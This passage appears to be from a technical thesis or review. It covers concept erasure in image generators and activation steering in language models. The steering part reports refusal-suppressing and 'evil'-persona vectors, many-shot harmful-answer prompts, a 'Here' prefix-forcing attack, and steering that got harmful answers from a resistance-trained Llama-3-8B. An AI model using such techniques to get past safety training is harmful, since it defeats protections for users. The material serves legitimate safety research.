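Separating correlated concepts can itself be an ill-conditioned problem. UCE shows this clearly. It uses the same least-squares formula as MEMIT, with embeddings of concepts in place of keys. If c is the embedding of the concept to erase and the columns of P are the embeddings of concepts to keep, the change to the weight matrix is

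ΔW = b (N⁻¹c)ᵀ, with N = ccᵀ + PPᵀ,

where b is the desired change in the output for c. The output for a kept concept p therefore changes by a fraction |cᵀN⁻¹p| / cᵀN⁻¹c of the change for c. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, use this relation to explain why erasing one concept damages related ones.

This explanation does not apply when the embeddings are linearly independent and UCE uses a pseudoinverse. Least squares can then fit every embedding exactly, so the fraction is zero for every concept in P. Any damage to a listed concept must have another cause, such as a ridge constant added to N.

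Suppose there is one concept to keep, and its embedding and that of the erased concept both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. Without a ridge constant, the output for the kept concept stays the same, but ΔW can change the output for other inputs of length 1 by up to 2.3 times the length of b. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the factor is 7.1. Adding a ridge constant of 0.1 to N when the similarity is 0.9 reduces the factor from 2.3 to 1.2, but the output for the kept concept then changes by 31% as much as the output for the erased one. The similarity is a property of the concepts, but the method determines whether it damages the kept concept directly or greatly magnifies changes elsewhere.

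Zhang and colleagues' method requires ΔW to leave every listed concept unchanged. Its magnification can be just as high when the erased concept is almost a combination of the listed ones, though they suggest dropping the weakest directions from a long list. In tests that erased one of ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE reduced accuracy on the other nine by an average of 6.7 percentage points, and their method reduced it by 2.4. On the newer FLUX, the reductions were 2.2 and 0.6 points.

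Their method still did some damage, partly because Stable Diffusion adds a position vector to each embedding and the constraint covers only the embedding itself. UCE did much less damage here than in Saha and colleagues' tests of the same image generator, where accuracy on the concepts to be kept fell by about 25 points. Saha and colleagues used more complicated prompts and many closely related concepts, so testing on a short list of objects can give a misleadingly good result.

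Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, tested the role of shared structure by changing only the direction that an existing method removes. They replaced the target's own vector t with (Σ + γI)⁻¹t, where Σ summarises the vectors of a few concepts to keep and γ is a ridge constant. The new direction gives less weight to whatever the target shares with those concepts.

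When erasing Snoopy, the modified method changed images of other characters less than the original method did: the change, measured by a distance called FID, fell from 5.72 to 4.43 for Mickey Mouse and from 8.56 to 7.42 for SpongeBob. Snoopy became slightly less recognisable, as intended. But when erasing Snoopy and Mickey together, the modified method removed Mickey less completely than the original did, possibly because it left more of what Mickey shares with other characters. These results support shared structure as a cause of the damage. The original method uses no covariance inverse, so an ill-conditioned inverse cannot have caused it.

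### Whether one direction can represent the behaviour

A vector can also fail because no single direction changes the behaviour on every input. Suppose 70% of inputs respond to a direction u₁ and 30% to a direction u₂, both of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. The average training difference is 0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂. Its component along u₁ is 0.55, so it works on the first group, but its component along u₂ is −0.05, so it slightly reverses the behaviour on the second. Vectors refitted on more data would agree more closely with each other but would still reverse the behaviour on 30% of inputs.

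The thesis gives this explanation for behaviours whose training pairs agree poorly with the steering vector. In the least steerable datasets, the differences from many individual pairs were nearly perpendicular to that vector. Vectors for the more steerable behaviours also stabilised with fewer examples.

This last result complicates the interpretation, because disagreement among pairs also makes the average noisier. If r is 24, a typical pair has a cosine of only 0.2 with the true direction. A correlation between disagreement and poor steering could therefore be due to noise as well as a bad linear model. The resampling results suggest that noise isn't the main cause, since the vectors were fairly stable at the sample sizes used.

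Inconsistent training pairs, such as pairs with the wrong label or pairs that differ in topic as well as behaviour, could produce the same pattern even if the behaviour has a single direction. To tell these cases apart, one can group the pairs by the direction of their differences and fit a vector to each group. If each vector works reliably on new inputs of its own kind, the behaviour probably needs several directions. If the groups do not reappear in new data, and correcting the pairs makes one vector work, the problem was in the training data. Neither result would be expected if the cause were ill-conditioning.

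Tan and colleagues' results suggest that steerability depends more on the behaviour or its dataset than on the particular network. Steerability had a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama and Qwen, although the models differ in size and training. This agreement could come from poorly matched pairs in the dataset or from behaviours that are hard to represent, but not from high gain peculiar to one network.

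### Whether steered activations are too unnatural

Another explanation is that steering puts the network in a state its training did not prepare it for. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they can produce only a countable set of activations, and adding a vector almost always gives an activation outside that set.

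The proof uses the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt. This distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with probability zero. Finding one set of weights that gives a positive distance rules out its being zero everywhere. The proof assumes random initial weights, but it extends to trained models because earlier work showed that training preserves the properties the proof needs.

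The result covers mean-difference vectors fitted on at least two examples per group. With one example per group, adding the difference between their activations to the negative example's activation would give exactly the positive example's. Mishra and colleagues also prove that a vector designed to match a natural activation at one token almost surely fails to match one at the next.

The experiments used three models with up to about a billion parameters, and vectors that suppressed refusal or induced an "evil" persona. A search over every possible token recovered the original prompts from normal activations but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. The experiments also included prompts with up to 64 examples of harmful answers, meant to imitate steering. With 32 or more examples, the models often answered harmful requests, but their activations were further from the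 steered activations than they were with no examples.

The theorem cannot explain why some edits fail, because it also applies to edits that succeed and to those too small to have any effect. How far a steered activation lies from natural ones might matter, but Mishra and colleagues leave that for future work. Their proof also does not cover quantised models, which round their numbers to a limited set of values, though tests on one such model gave similar results.

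The distance explanation can still be tested by measuring the Mahalanobis distance of each input's steered activation from normal activations at several steering strengths. If reversals occur mainly at large distances and disappear at lower strengths, unnatural activations are a plausible cause. If very small edits within the normal range change the output sharply, high gain is more likely. If such edits produce small but consistent changes in the wrong direction, the vector is wrong for those inputs.

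Mishra and colleagues also conclude that success with steering in safety tests does not imply that a prompt could achieve the same result. They compared steering with a simple attack that forces the answer to begin with "Here". On a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist changes to its activations, the attack never worked, but steering produced harmful answers to 91% of the requests.
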